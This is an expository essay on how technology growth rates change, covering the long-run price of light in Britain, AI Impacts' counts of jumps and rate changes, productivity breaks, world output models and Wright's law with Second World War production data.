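DNA sequencing had one major change of method in the years NHGRI tracked, while lighting has had several, from candles to gas, kerosene, electric bulbs and light-emitting diodes (LEDs). In Britain, the price of light changed little for centuries, then halved about every 20 years in the 19th century and about every 14 years in the 20th. Gas and electric light arrived with little or no price advantage and then got cheaper for decades, so no single new lamp explains the decline.

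### The price of light and the price of fuel

The lumen is a unit for the visible light a lamp gives off. A wax candle gives off about 13 lumens and a 100-watt filament bulb about 1,600, according to Our World in Data's *The price for lighting in the United Kingdom* (2026). A lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour, so the bulb produces a million lumen-hours in 625 hours.

People buy candles, gas or electricity, but the amount of light they get also depends on the lamp:

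price of light = price of energy ÷ efficiency of the lamp

In 1800, a kilowatt-hour of energy from tallow (animal fat) and other lighting fuels cost about 25 pence in 2000 prices and produced about 36 lumen-hours of light. A lumen-hour therefore cost 0.69 pence, or roughly £6,900 per million lumen-hours. If a better lamp doubles the light from each kilowatt-hour, the price of light halves even if the price of fuel stays the same.

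### Nordhaus's light meter

Nordhaus estimated the price of light from prehistory to 1992 in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality* (Nordhaus, 1996). He measured some of the oldest light sources himself. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 9 kilograms of wood over three hours and recorded the firelight with a light meter. He then filled a Roman lamp with sesame oil, and about an eggcupful burned all day, more brightly than the fire. The efficiencies below are Nordhaus's estimates, as reported in Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*.

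| Light source | Lumens per watt | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Open fire | 0.0024 | |
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.060 | 25× |
| Spermaceti (whale wax) candle | 0.10 | 1.7× |
| Early gas lamp | 0.25 | 2.4× |
| Filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 | 11× |
| Filament bulb, 1990 | 14 | 5.4× |
| Compact fluorescent lamp, 1992 | 68 | 4.8× |

Nordhaus also calculated how long people had to work for 1,000 lumen-hours of light, which a modern bulb produces in less than an hour. It took 58 hours of work in the Palaeolithic, 5.4 hours in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992. A Babylonian had to work 41 hours for about the same amount of light, according to Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014). These times fell partly because wages rose, so the drop overstates the progress in lighting itself.

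Conventional price indices missed most of the fall in the price of light. Nordhaus found they had overstated its growth since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600, or about 3.6% a year. An index that follows the price of candles, then gas, then electricity records changes in each fuel's price but not the extra light people get when they change lamps. The official index for microprocessors had a similar fault after 2006.

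AIER, an American economic research institute, quotes Nordhaus's estimates that lamp efficiency grew 0.04% a year from Babylonian lamps to the candles of the early 1800s, and 3.5% a year from 1800 to 1992. The second rate is nearly 90 times the first, but it depends heavily on the last lamp in the series. The switch from a filament bulb in 1990 to a compact fluorescent lamp in 1992 accounts for almost a quarter of the doublings in efficiency since 1800. If the series ended in 1990, the rate would be about 2.8% a year.

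### Seven centuries of British prices

*Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2005) estimates the average price of the light that people in Britain used. It weights each source by its market share, so a new lamp affects the average only as people adopt it. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) revises the series. The table gives prices per million lumen-hours from the 2005 series, in pounds of the year 2000, and the rates of decline that each series implies.

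| Period | Main change in lighting | Price at start | Price at end | Halvings per year (2005) | Halvings per year (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1300–1750 | Tallow candles throughout | £19,875 | £13,690 | 0.001 | 0.001 (from 1711) |
| 1750–1800 | Tallow candles throughout | £13,690 | £6,630 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 1800–1850 | Gas replaces candles | £6,630 | £1,175 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| 1850–1900 | Gas improves, kerosene spreads | £1,175 | £276 | 0.042 | 0.068 |
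| 1900–1950 | Electricity replaces gas | £276 | £10 | 0.096 | 0.076 |
| 1950–2000 | Electricity | £10 | £1.70 | 0.051 | 0.057 |

The two versions give similar rates of decline over whole centuries. The price of light fell by 0.046 or 0.050 halvings a year in the 19th century and by 0.073 or 0.066 in the 20th. The versions differ more over shorter periods, mainly because the price for 1850 is £1,175 in the earlier version and £2,600 in the later one. After 1850, the decline slowed slightly in the earlier version but doubled its pace in the later one.

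### Did each new lamp lower the price once, or start a faster decline?

Gas made light only slightly cheaper at first. Fouquet (2011) estimates in *Divergences in Long Run Trends in the Prices of Energy* that gas cost about 50% more than tallow per unit of energy in the 1820s. But gas lamps were twice as efficient as candles, so gaslight was about 25% cheaper than candlelight. The price of candlelight would have taken 20 years to fall that far at its average rate of decline from 1750 to 1800.

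The larger gains came later. By 1850, gas cost half as much as tallow per unit of energy, and gaslight was at least four times cheaper than candlelight. The efficiency of gas lamps rose thirteenfold, from 68 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour in 1800 to 880 in 1950, according to Our World in Data's *Light at night*. *Light at night* concludes that switching sources mattered more than improvements within each source. That seems wrong for gas, where the switch looks large in the averages because most people changed to gas lamps after the lamps had already improved.

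Kerosene gave cheaper light than candles from its introduction in the mid-19th century, and the price of oil then fell sixfold by 1900. This mattered most to poorer households, which could afford an oil lamp but not gas pipes. Kerosene never supplied more than a fifth of Britain's light, so it had only a modest effect on the average price of light.

Electric light was a luxury at first. In 1900, electricity cost 25 times as much as gas per unit of energy, and electric lamps were seven times as efficient as gas lamps, so electric light cost more than three times as much as gaslight. By 1930, electricity cost five times as much as gas and electric lamps were ten times as efficient, so electric light was half the price of gaslight. Electric light became cheaper than gaslight only in the 1920s, more than forty years after the invention of the bulb, partly because gas lamps improved greatly in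 response to competition from electric light.

Electricity began a period of faster decline in the average price of light in the first half of the 20th century, again without a one-time jump. The efficiency of electric lamps rose fivefold from 1879 to 1913, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*, but bulbs changed little after the 1930s.

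The compact fluorescent lamp is the best candidate for a jump, because it was about five times as efficient as the filament bulb it competed with. But consumers adopted it slowly, and in 2012 Fouquet and Pearson thought it had only begun to affect the average price of light.

A new energy source can cut the price of light abruptly for a household that switches, while the average price across the country falls gradually. By 1826, every British town with more than 10,000 people had a gas company, but many households could not afford gas until coin-operated meters arrived in the 1890s. Our World in Data plots five-year averages, which smooth the series further by spreading a one-year fall over five years.

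### Better lamps or cheaper energy?

Fouquet and Pearson's figures make it possible to separate the effects of energy prices and lamp efficiency on the price of light. Halving the energy price or doubling lamp efficiency halves the price of light, so the first two columns should add up to the third.

| Period | Halvings from cheaper energy | Halvings from better lamps | Halvings in the price of light |
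|---|---|---|---|
| 1300–1750 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1750–1800 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 1800–1850 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1850–1900 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 1900–1950 | −0.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 1950–2000 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

(The rows that begin or end in 1900 don't add up. The energy price and efficiency for that year imply a price of £120 per million lumen-hours, less than half the published £276, perhaps because the averages use different weights. The total for 1850–1950 is almost exactly right.)

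Better lamps account for about three-quarters of the total fall in the price of light since 1300. That share includes switches to new sources of light, which often need a more expensive form of energy. From 1900 to 1950, the average price of energy for lighting seems to have risen, although the price of electricity fell from about 86 pence a kilowatt-hour to roughly 10. The average rose because people were switching from cheap gas to electricity.

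Cheaper power was the main reason households could afford to switch from gas to electric light. Between 1900 and 1930, the price of electric light fell sevenfold relative to gaslight. A factor of five came from the falling price of electricity relative to gas, and only a factor of 1.4 from the growing efficiency advantage of electric lamps. Without cheaper electricity, most households would have kept their gas lamps, even though the table shows the whole gain of the period as coming from lamps.

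Neither column includes the cost of lamps. Fouquet and Pearson could not find enough long-run data on lamp prices. The series therefore leaves out the cost of gas fittings, which kept poorer households on candles and kerosene, and would not show any fall in the price of bulbs.

### When did the decline speed up?

In a radio interview that WFDD carried, Nordhaus said that improvements were very modest from Babylonian times until around 1800, when the pace changed enormously. But Our World in Data's copy of his modern series has only nine dates, starting with 1800 and 1845, and none between 1940 and 1990. With so few points, the acceleration could have begun decades before or after 1800.

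The British data suggest that the decline in the price of light began before gas. The price halved between 1750 and 1800, when nearly everyone still used candles, mostly because tallow became cheaper. But 1750 may be a misleading starting point. A new tax on candles early in the century added about 10% to the price of light, and the ten-year average price rose by nearly 50% between 1700 and the mid-1740s. That rise hardly shows in a table with one figure every fifty years. The price in 1800 was only 40% lower than in 1500, and that difference could be an ordinary fluctuation in the price of animal fat.

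The early figures are also very uncertain. Many come from the records of one or a few institutions in the south of England, and some are interpolations between known years. Our World in Data gives a price of £40,800 for the 1300s, twice the figure in the 2005 table. Nordhaus's efficiency figure for early gas lamps is almost four times the one Our World in Data gives for 1800. Fouquet and Pearson advise readers to look at orders of magnitude over several decades and ignore year-to-year changes.

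Errors of this size are much too small to explain the acceleration. Even if the price in 1300 was £40,800, the decline up to 1750 was only 0.0035 halvings a year, less than a tenth of the 19th-century rate. But the data are consistent with a starting date anywhere from about 1750 to the 1820s, and they can't show whether the change was sudden. A formal break test would give an unreliable date because the data points are fifty years apart.

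### LEDs and the limit on lumens per watt

LEDs have again made lamps more efficient. In November 2025, nearly all lamps on the market were LEDs, according to ISA (2025), a lighting industry alliance. About half of the models produced less than 110 lumens per watt, and 1% produced more than 210. The average lamp in use in Britain in 2000 produced 25 lumens per watt. If British homes and offices now used typical LED lamps, average efficiency would have risen about fourfold in 25 years, somewhat faster than it rose in the 20th century.

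The lamps on sale are now improving slowly. In ISA's data, the share of models above 160 lumens per watt rose from 4% in April 2022 to 10% in November 2025, but the median efficiency rose by about 5%. The data doesn't account for sales, so the lamps people buy may have improved faster or slower.

The number of lumens a lamp can produce per watt also has a physical limit, because the lumen measures light by how sensitive the human eye is to it. The eye is most sensitive to green light with a wavelength of 555 nanometres, and a lamp that turned all its power into that colour would produce 683 lumens per watt, according to SPIE's *Luminous Efficacy*. White light also needs red and blue, which the eye sees less well. Murphy's *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light* (2013) calculates a limit of 250 to 370 lumens per watt for an ideal white source, depending mostly on how much of the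 spectrum the light has to include. The U.S. Department of Energy's *2018 Solid-State Lighting* (2019) gives a practical limit of 255 lumens per watt for LEDs that use a phosphor to convert some of their light to other colours, and a theoretical limit of 325 for LEDs that emit every colour directly.

A lamp that produces 107 lumens per watt, about the current median, can therefore double in efficiency at most 1.8 more times, or only 1.3 times if the limit is 255 lumens per watt. At the 20th-century rate of 0.056 doublings a year, typical lamps would reach the limit in 22 to 32 years. The limit makes a slowdown in lamp efficiency much easier to predict than most rate changes, but it doesn't make the date of the slowdown much easier to predict. Once lamps reach the limit, the energy cost of light can fall only as fast as the price of electricity. From 1950 to 2000, cheaper energy contributed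 0.026 halvings a year to the fall in the price of light, about half the total rate.

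## How common are rate changes compared with jumps?

Computing, DNA sequencing and lighting all changed pace at least once, but they are poor evidence of how often an ordinary technology does, because people study them partly for their dramatic progress. The largest collection of cases comes from AI Impacts, which set out to count jumps and noted rate changes along the way. It found jumps in 20 of 38 trends and sharp rate changes in roughly 15. Neither figure is a fair estimate for technology in general, and the number of rate changes depends heavily on which curve one expects a trend to follow.

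### What AI Impacts counted

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 case studies, from ship sizes to chess programs. Twenty trends had at least one jump worth more than ten years of progress at the old rate. There were 88 jumps from 63 events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Many of these jumps appear in sparse or noisy records, and AI Impacts judged only 20 to be clear departures from an established trend. Ten events produced clear jumps worth more than a hundred years of progress.

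AI Impacts picked these cases because they looked discontinuous. It collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It then investigated some of the ones it could find data for. It therefore describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

Jumps were also much more common in some kinds of measure than in others.

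| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump over 10 years | With a jump over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A feature such as ship size is only part of what buyers want, so someone can push it far beyond its trend by sacrificing something else. Only three of the 38 trends, such as the real price of books, measured overall value, and none of those three had a jump. Grace cautions that these three were especially hard to measure.

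AI Impacts also gives an annual rate of 0.02%, calculated by dividing all the jumps by all the years of data. This rate is hard to interpret because, with 88 jumps, it implies about 440,000 years of data, most of which must be prehistoric. The altitude series, for example, includes an estimate of how high early humans could throw a rock.

### How the method handled a change of pace

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* gives a good example of a trend speeding up. It tracks the most intense artificial light of each period, regardless of price. For more than two thousand years, from lenses that focused sunlight to the mercury arc lamps of 1936, the record grew by about 0.4% a year. In 1943, Manhattan Project scientists began making far brighter flashes by setting off explosives in argon gas, a jump equal to about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

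By then, two points in a row had been far above the old trend, so AI Impacts started a new trend from the arc lamp of 1936. It restarted the trend again in 1961, from the first laser, built the year before. It found no more jumps after that, although maximum light intensity doubled every four months for the first fifteen years of lasers. Decades of extremely fast growth therefore add only one jump to the count.

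When data points are far apart, the method can also count a rate change as a jump, which may have happened with books. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, the doubling time for European book production falls from 104 years to 43 after the invention of the printing press, making growth about 2.4 times as fast. The data points before 1500 are a century apart. If the growth rate had changed in 1400, the next century would have brought as much progress as 242 years at the old rate, putting the point for 1500 142 years ahead of the trend without any jump. If it had changed in 1450, closer to when Gutenberg began printing, the point would have been 71 years ahead. AI Impacts measured a jump of 180 years, so the rate change alone could account for about 40% to 80% of it.

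Grace observed that jumps and rate changes tend to occur together. She estimated that 15 of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp rate change, and that in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. At most one of the 18 trends without a jump had a sharp rate change. Grace infers that if the relationship is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming, but warns that these numbers are not careful measurements. Some of the overlap comes from the method, because AI Impacts' definition counts a large rate change in sparse data as a jump.

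### A rough tally of the case studies

AI Impacts reports a change in the rate of progress in six of its 21 areas. The figures in the table are from AI Impacts, except for the later rate for light intensity, which is from Grace.

| Measure | Start of faster pace | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | After the printing press | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years | 2.4 |
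| Longest bridge span | About 1826 | 0.25 feet a year | 35 feet a year | 140 |
| Maximum light intensity | About 1943 | 0.4% a year | 90% a year | 160 |
| Highest superconducting temperature | About 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 |
| Airspeed record | 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Land speed record | First jet-powered cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |

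(The case study on light gives growth of 190% a year after 1943, which would have raised intensity by 30 orders of magnitude by 2008. It also puts the best lasers 16 orders of magnitude above the argon flash, which fits Grace's 90% much better. Someone probably confused multiplying by 1.9 with growing by 190%.)

At least four more areas imply a rate change. One is the height of structures, because of the pyramids, and another is altitude, where AI Impacts chose whichever start for the past trend fitted best at each point. By the figures in its *Historic trends in altitude* (2018), the record grew by 1.5% a year between a balloon flight in 1803 and the German Paris Gun of 1918, then by 5.6% a year until the V-2 rocket of 1944. The other two are the speeds at which passengers and military payloads could cross the Atlantic, because aeroplanes were improving faster than ships when they took over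 both records.

In total, ten of the 21 areas had a rate change, compared with 14 that had a jump of more than ten years. Land speed is the only one of the ten without such a jump, though AI Impacts finds several if it divides the record into shorter trends. Cotton gins might be an eleventh area, since Grace thinks they were improving faster and faster before Eli Whitney's gin of 1793, but the early figures are unreliable. The ten areas are not all independent, because the passenger and military records were the same until the first intercontinental missile in 1957.

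Several of these rate changes did not last. If the car speed record had kept rising by 164 mph a year, it would have passed 5,000 mph before the end of the 20th century, but the record set in 1997 was 763 mph. The airspeed series ends with a record from 1976 that still stands, and the burst of growth from the pyramids lasted about a century. Of the six changes in the table, only those in books, bridges and light intensity clearly lasted more than fifty years.

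The ratios also make the changes look larger than they are, because four of them compare absolute growth per year instead of percentage growth. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*, the longest span was 449 feet in 1430, 577 feet in 1826 and 6,532 feet in 1998. It grew about 0.06% a year before 1826 and 1.4% a year afterward, a ratio of about 22 instead of 140. AI Impacts also found no clear turning point in the record, so 1826 is mostly a convenient place to divide it.

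For superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, the 14-fold change shrinks to about twofold in percentage terms. The record temperature rose by nearly 3% a year from 1911 to 1986, and 5.7 kelvin is about 6% of the roughly 90 kelvin researchers reached in 1987.

The rate change in airspeed may not show up if the whole record is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The record went from about 7 mph in 1903 to 822 mph in 1955, an average of 10% a year. Adding 129 mph a year for the next decade would also have been growth of about 10% a year. However, the first years of flight raised the earlier average a lot, so growth may still have picked up compared with the years just before 1956.

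### Acceleration without a breakpoint

A count of sharp changes leaves out trends that speed up gradually, and these may be common in information technology. In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues examined six long records of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which went back to the 19th century. They rejected steady exponential growth in all six, and the data were consistent with doubling times that kept getting shorter.

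AI Impacts looked at similar data on telecommunications and found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. It measured the amount of information a system could carry multiplied by the distance, and Grace describes the result as "just pretty smooth". Together, the two findings suggest that progress in telecommunications sped up greatly with no jump and no obvious date when its growth rate changed. Telecommunications is therefore not included in either of AI Impacts' counts.

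We shouldn't expect the same of most technologies, because information technology is famous for its rapid progress and so is not a random choice. Growth can also speed up over a century and a half and still have long slow periods, as it did in computing between 1975 and 1985.

### Breaks in national productivity

Productivity figures avoid one of the problems with AI Impacts' cases, because statisticians compile them for every advanced country whether or not anything dramatic happened. In *Productivity Trends in Advanced Countries between 1890 and 2012* (2016), Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat looked for breaks in the productivity trends of 13 countries and dated them. They found two waves of faster growth, a large one that followed the spread of electricity, engines and chemicals, and a smaller one from information technology. The first wave reached the United States well before Europe and Japan.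 Growth sped up and slowed down several times in about 120 years, so on this evidence rate changes are normal in national productivity.

Not all of these breaks mark lasting changes in growth, however. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. Once nearly everyone had electric light, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. An invention like this produces two breaks, one when growth speeds up and another when it slows down. National productivity also depends on wars, education and economic policy, so many of its breaks may have little to do with technology.

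In *Additive Growth* (2022), Philippon finds far fewer breaks by assuming a different curve. He argues that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage, and that this amount rarely changes. In the American data, the main change comes around 1930, when electricity was transforming industry.

The choice of curve matters because constant yearly gains look like a slowdown if one expects constant percentage growth. Suppose a productivity index starts at 100 and gains two points every year. It grows by 2% in the first year, but by only 1% a year once it reaches 200, fifty years later. With enough data, a test for a break in the growth rate would detect a slowdown, although the yearly gain never changed. For this reason, Philippon finds the recent slowdown in productivity growth much less puzzling than most economists do.

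There is no neutral way to decide which curve is right. A proportional growth rate is the natural measure for quantities that have grown by many orders of magnitude, such as computing power. American productivity has grown much less, so a straight line and an exponential are harder to tell apart, and the number of breaks an analyst finds depends on which one they start with.

### World output: two rate changes or none?

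The same disagreement exists about the whole of economic history. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted three periods of steady exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, to estimates of world output going back two million years. Output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and every few decades or faster in the industrial era. It grew by a factor of a few hundred in each of the first two periods, and growth in each new period was roughly a hundred times as fast as in the one before.

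Hanson counts two major rate changes in two million years. In Hanson's fit, the change to industry was smoother than the change to farming, because industry complemented farming, while farming had largely replaced hunting. Hanson considers the pattern weak evidence that an even faster growth mode could begin within the next century. The evidence is weak because it rests on only two transitions.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) describes a similar history with one accelerating curve:

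growth rate = s × (world output)^B

Here s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, so growth is hyperbolic, as described earlier. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, which means the growth rate rises a little faster than the square root of output. The model also includes random shocks, which can keep growth above or below the curve for long periods. Davidson, Roodman's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, says the model was fitted to 12,000 years of data.

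A smooth curve can produce nearly the same total acceleration as a sequence of modes. Suppose output grows 300-fold during a mode and the next mode is 100 times as fast. With B at about 0.8, the formula gives a 96-fold increase in the growth rate (300^0.8 ≈ 96). The two accounts differ mainly in how growth changes between those points. On Hanson's account, the growth rate stays the same for thousands of years and then changes, while on Roodman's it rises throughout. Estimates of ancient output are too sparse and uncertain to show which is right.

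More recent data are better, and they fit a steady mode more easily. Davidson puts world growth at about 3% a year since 1900. At that rate, output grew about 35-fold in 120 years. According to Roodman's formula, that should have raised the growth rate sevenfold, but no such rise occurred. This counts against Roodman's model but doesn't refute it, because the model's random shocks allow for a century of growth below what the formula predicts.

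The Industrial Revolution is harder to classify. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* notes that one could call the last 10,000 years of world output continuous, because they fit a single hyperbola, or discontinuous, because industry seems to appear suddenly on a scale of millennia. Hanson's reading would give two rate changes and Roodman's none, with no disagreement about how much the economy grew. Anyone counting rate changes therefore has to specify the curve first, since fitting exponentials will split a smooth acceleration into as many breaks as the data allow.

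### What base rate is defensible?

In AI Impacts' collection, about two in five measures had a sharp change in growth rate at some point, and about half had a jump. But people suggested these measures because their progress looked abrupt, and many of the records go back a century or more, so the share of technologies in general with a large, sudden change of either kind is probably lower. The share with a modest rate change could easily be higher, because a 50% increase in the growth rate would be invisible in many of these series.

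We can't convert that two in five into an annual probability of a rate change, because AI Impacts' trends cover very different lengths of time, from two years of image recognition results to thousands of years of structure heights. Grace also counted how many trends had at least one rate change, not how many changes each trend had.

Farmer and Lafond tested their forecasts on 53 technologies. These are a better sample of ordinary costs and prices, because the researchers weren't looking for abrupt progress. The results are some evidence against frequent large rate changes, but Farmer and Lafond didn't count the breaks in the trends.

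Nobody seems to have published an unbiased count of rate changes and jumps. Whoever made one would have to choose the series before looking at their shapes, and decide in advance which curve to fit, the smallest slope ratio that matters and how long the new rate must last. Even then, the count would miss many small or recent rate changes, because rate changes can take years to distinguish from noise.

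If a technology changes its growth rate about once a century, as American productivity does on Philippon's reading, the chance of at least one change in a given decade is about 10%. If it does so every 20 years, as computing roughly has since 1945, the chance is about 40%. Most technologies that improve steadily probably fall between the two, but that is a guess based on one national economy and one unusually fast-moving industry.

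## Why do growth rates change?

The cost of a technology falls as people make it, study it and redesign it. The rate of decline can therefore change because they put in more effort or because the same effort achieves more. Wright's law helps separate these causes because it relates cost to production rather than to time.

### Wright's law

The law takes its name from Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of making aeroplanes in 1936:

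C = aQ^(−w)

C is the cost of one unit, Q is cumulative production (the number of units ever made), and a is the cost of the first unit. The exponent w measures how quickly cost falls as Q grows. Each doubling of Q multiplies cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.322, cost falls by 20%. Wright found roughly a 20% fall per doubling for aeroplanes.

Time does not appear in the equation, but Sahal showed in 1979 how it is connected to a time trend. In natural logarithms, the law becomes:

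ln C = ln a − w ln Q

If Q grows at a steady rate g from a starting value Q₀, then ln Q = ln Q₀ + gt, and

ln C = (ln a − w ln Q₀) − wgt

On a logarithmic scale, this is a straight line that falls by wg a year. If cumulative production doubles every three years, g is 0.231. With w at 0.322, cost then falls by 0.074 a year in log units, or 7.2%. If g doubled, the slope would eventually double too, even if a and w stayed the same. A trend can therefore bend on a chart of cost against time but stay straight on a chart of cost against cumulative production.

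### When output jumps, and when it grows faster

How cost changes depends on how output changes. Suppose an industry's annual output has long doubled every three years, then quadruples at once and returns to its old growth rate. Cumulative production gradually approaches four times what it would have been, so cost settles at 4^(−0.322), or 0.64, times its old trend. In general, if output rises once by a factor of m, cost ends up at m^(−w) times its old trend and falls at its old rate again.

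Suppose output starts doubling every 18 months instead. The table compares the two changes. The rates are yearly rates of decline at each moment.

| Years after the change | Output quadruples once: cost relative to old trend | Rate of decline | Output grows twice as fast: cost relative to old trend | Rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 25.7% | 1.00 | 7.2% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 16.8% | 0.99 | 8.7% |
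| 3 | 0.74 | 11.2% | 0.93 | 11.2% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 8.7% | 0.78 | 13.1% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 7.7% | 0.59 | 13.7% |
| 20 | 0.64 | 7.2% | 0.28 | 13.8% |

A jump in output makes cost fall faster for a while rather than drop all at once, because cumulative production takes time to quadruple. Faster output growth causes a lasting change in the rate at which cost falls, but that change takes years to develop. In year 3, cost is falling by 11.2% a year in both cases, so the current rate alone would not show whether output had jumped or started growing faster.

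The delay also makes the change appear to happen later than it did. If an analyst extended the final, faster cost trend backwards, it would meet the old trend three years after output growth changed.

Slowdowns work in a similar way. If annual output levelled off, each doubling of cumulative production would take longer than the last, and the cost decline would slow from 7.2% a year to 3.4% after five years and 2.2% after ten. A saturated market can therefore slow progress even if the technology is far from a physical limit.

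### Steady growth hides the cause

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law against several other formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. For each past year, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data and forecast what came next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a steady exponential decline over time did nearly as well. A formula based on annual output, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short periods. The differences between these formulas were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies.

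The forecasts were so similar because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Sahal showed that Wright's law and a time trend are equivalent under those conditions. Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula that combined the two. It fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so poor that they dropped it from the comparison.

In the example where cumulative production doubles every three years and cost falls by 7.2% a year, experience might explain all of the decline (w = 0.322), half of it (w = 0.161) or none of it, with the rest coming from progress that would have happened anyway. All three explanations fit the past equally well. But if output growth doubled, cost would eventually fall by 13.8%, 10.6% or 7.2% a year, respectively. Nagy and colleagues make the same point about solar panels, whose production was doubling roughly every three years, and acknowledge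 that their data can't show which explanation is right.

Irregular production would help distinguish Wright's law from a time trend, but cumulative production smooths out most irregularities. If output doubles every three years, the latest year accounts for about a fifth of cumulative production, so a 20% shortfall in that year lowers the total by only 4%. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) show mathematically that estimates of the Wright's law exponent, w, are less precise when cumulative production grows this smoothly. In their forecasts for 51 products, Wright's law and a time trend again performed similarly, even though they gave Wright's law the actual later production figures.

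They also cite evidence against Wright's law. Funk and Magee found large improvements in technologies that had little or no commercial production. Magee and colleagues used patents as a measure of experience and found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where patenting did not grow exponentially. At the least, production can't be the only source of progress.

### Falling costs also raise output

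A more serious objection is that falling costs may cause production to rise, rather than the reverse. People buy more of something when it gets cheaper, so cost and cumulative production would be correlated even if manufacturers learned nothing from production. Nordhaus put this objection into a simple model, described in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020).

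In the model, cost falls by u a year because of outside progress, such as better materials from another industry. It also falls by w times the growth rate of cumulative production. Demand would grow by k a year at a constant price, and each 1% fall in price adds another e% to it. If production and cumulative production grow at the same steady rate, solving the two equations gives:

yearly fall in cost = (u + wk) ÷ (1 − we)

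measured w = (u + wk) ÷ (ue + k)

The second formula gives the exponent that an analyst would find by comparing cost with cumulative production. Suppose the true w is zero, outside progress cuts cost by 5% a year, demand would grow by 10% a year at a constant price, and e is 1. Output then grows by 15% a year, and the measured w is 5/15, or one-third. Cost would fall by 21% with each doubling of cumulative production, close to the rate for Wright's aeroplanes, even though production had no effect on cost.

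DNA sequencing may be a real example. For a centre with a fixed budget, k is zero and e is 1, because output rises exactly as fast as cost falls. The measured w is then 1 regardless of the true w, which means that cost falls by 50% with each doubling of production. NHGRI's figures show about the same rate for the burst from 2007 to 2011.

But two-way causation doesn't mean that learning has no effect. If w really is 0.322 and the other numbers stay the same, cost falls by 0.12 a year in log units, compared with 0.08 if demand did not respond to price. Cheaper products sell more, and the extra production makes them cheaper still. (The formula works only if we is less than 1. Otherwise, this feedback would have no steady rate.)

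The first formula also shows why faster growth in demand may change the cost trend less than expected. In this example, doubling k from 10% to 20% a year makes cost fall only 39% faster, because outside progress continues at its old rate.

### Evidence from the Second World War

Measuring the effect of production on cost requires a case in which output changed for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond and colleagues used American military production in the Second World War, when orders depended mainly on what the armed forces needed. A review board appointed in 1943 wrote that in war the criterion "is not low costs but victory". American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold from 1940 to 1942.

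Output also rose, levelled off and fell, so it did not follow a steady exponential. For example, Ford's production of the M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even after that, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current scale of production. Across the whole study, monthly output had little effect on cost once experience and time were taken into account.

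Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. One covers the labour needed to build aircraft, ships and vehicles each month, partly from Ford's archives. Another matches production figures with an early and a late cost for each of 523 products, taken from a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The third contains price indices for the War Department's branches. For each dataset, they estimated how much of the monthly change in cost was associated with the growth of cumulative production and how much with the passage of time.

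| Data | Number of series | Average monthly fall in cost | Fall in cost per doubling of production | Share of decline credited to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 152 | 6.4% | 14% | 67% |
| Unit costs | 523 | 0.8% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 7 | 0.8% | 7% | 46% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concludes, as its earlier version did, that experience and outside progress mattered about equally. If the same were true of the earlier example, doubling the growth rate of output would raise the yearly fall in cost from 7.2% to about 10.6%, instead of the 13.8% that Wright's law alone implies.

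The even split is approximate because Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much of each product the country had made before the war. For aircraft, they assumed every model began with experience equal to a fifth of its wartime production. Other plausible assumptions raise the share of outside progress to as much as 70%.

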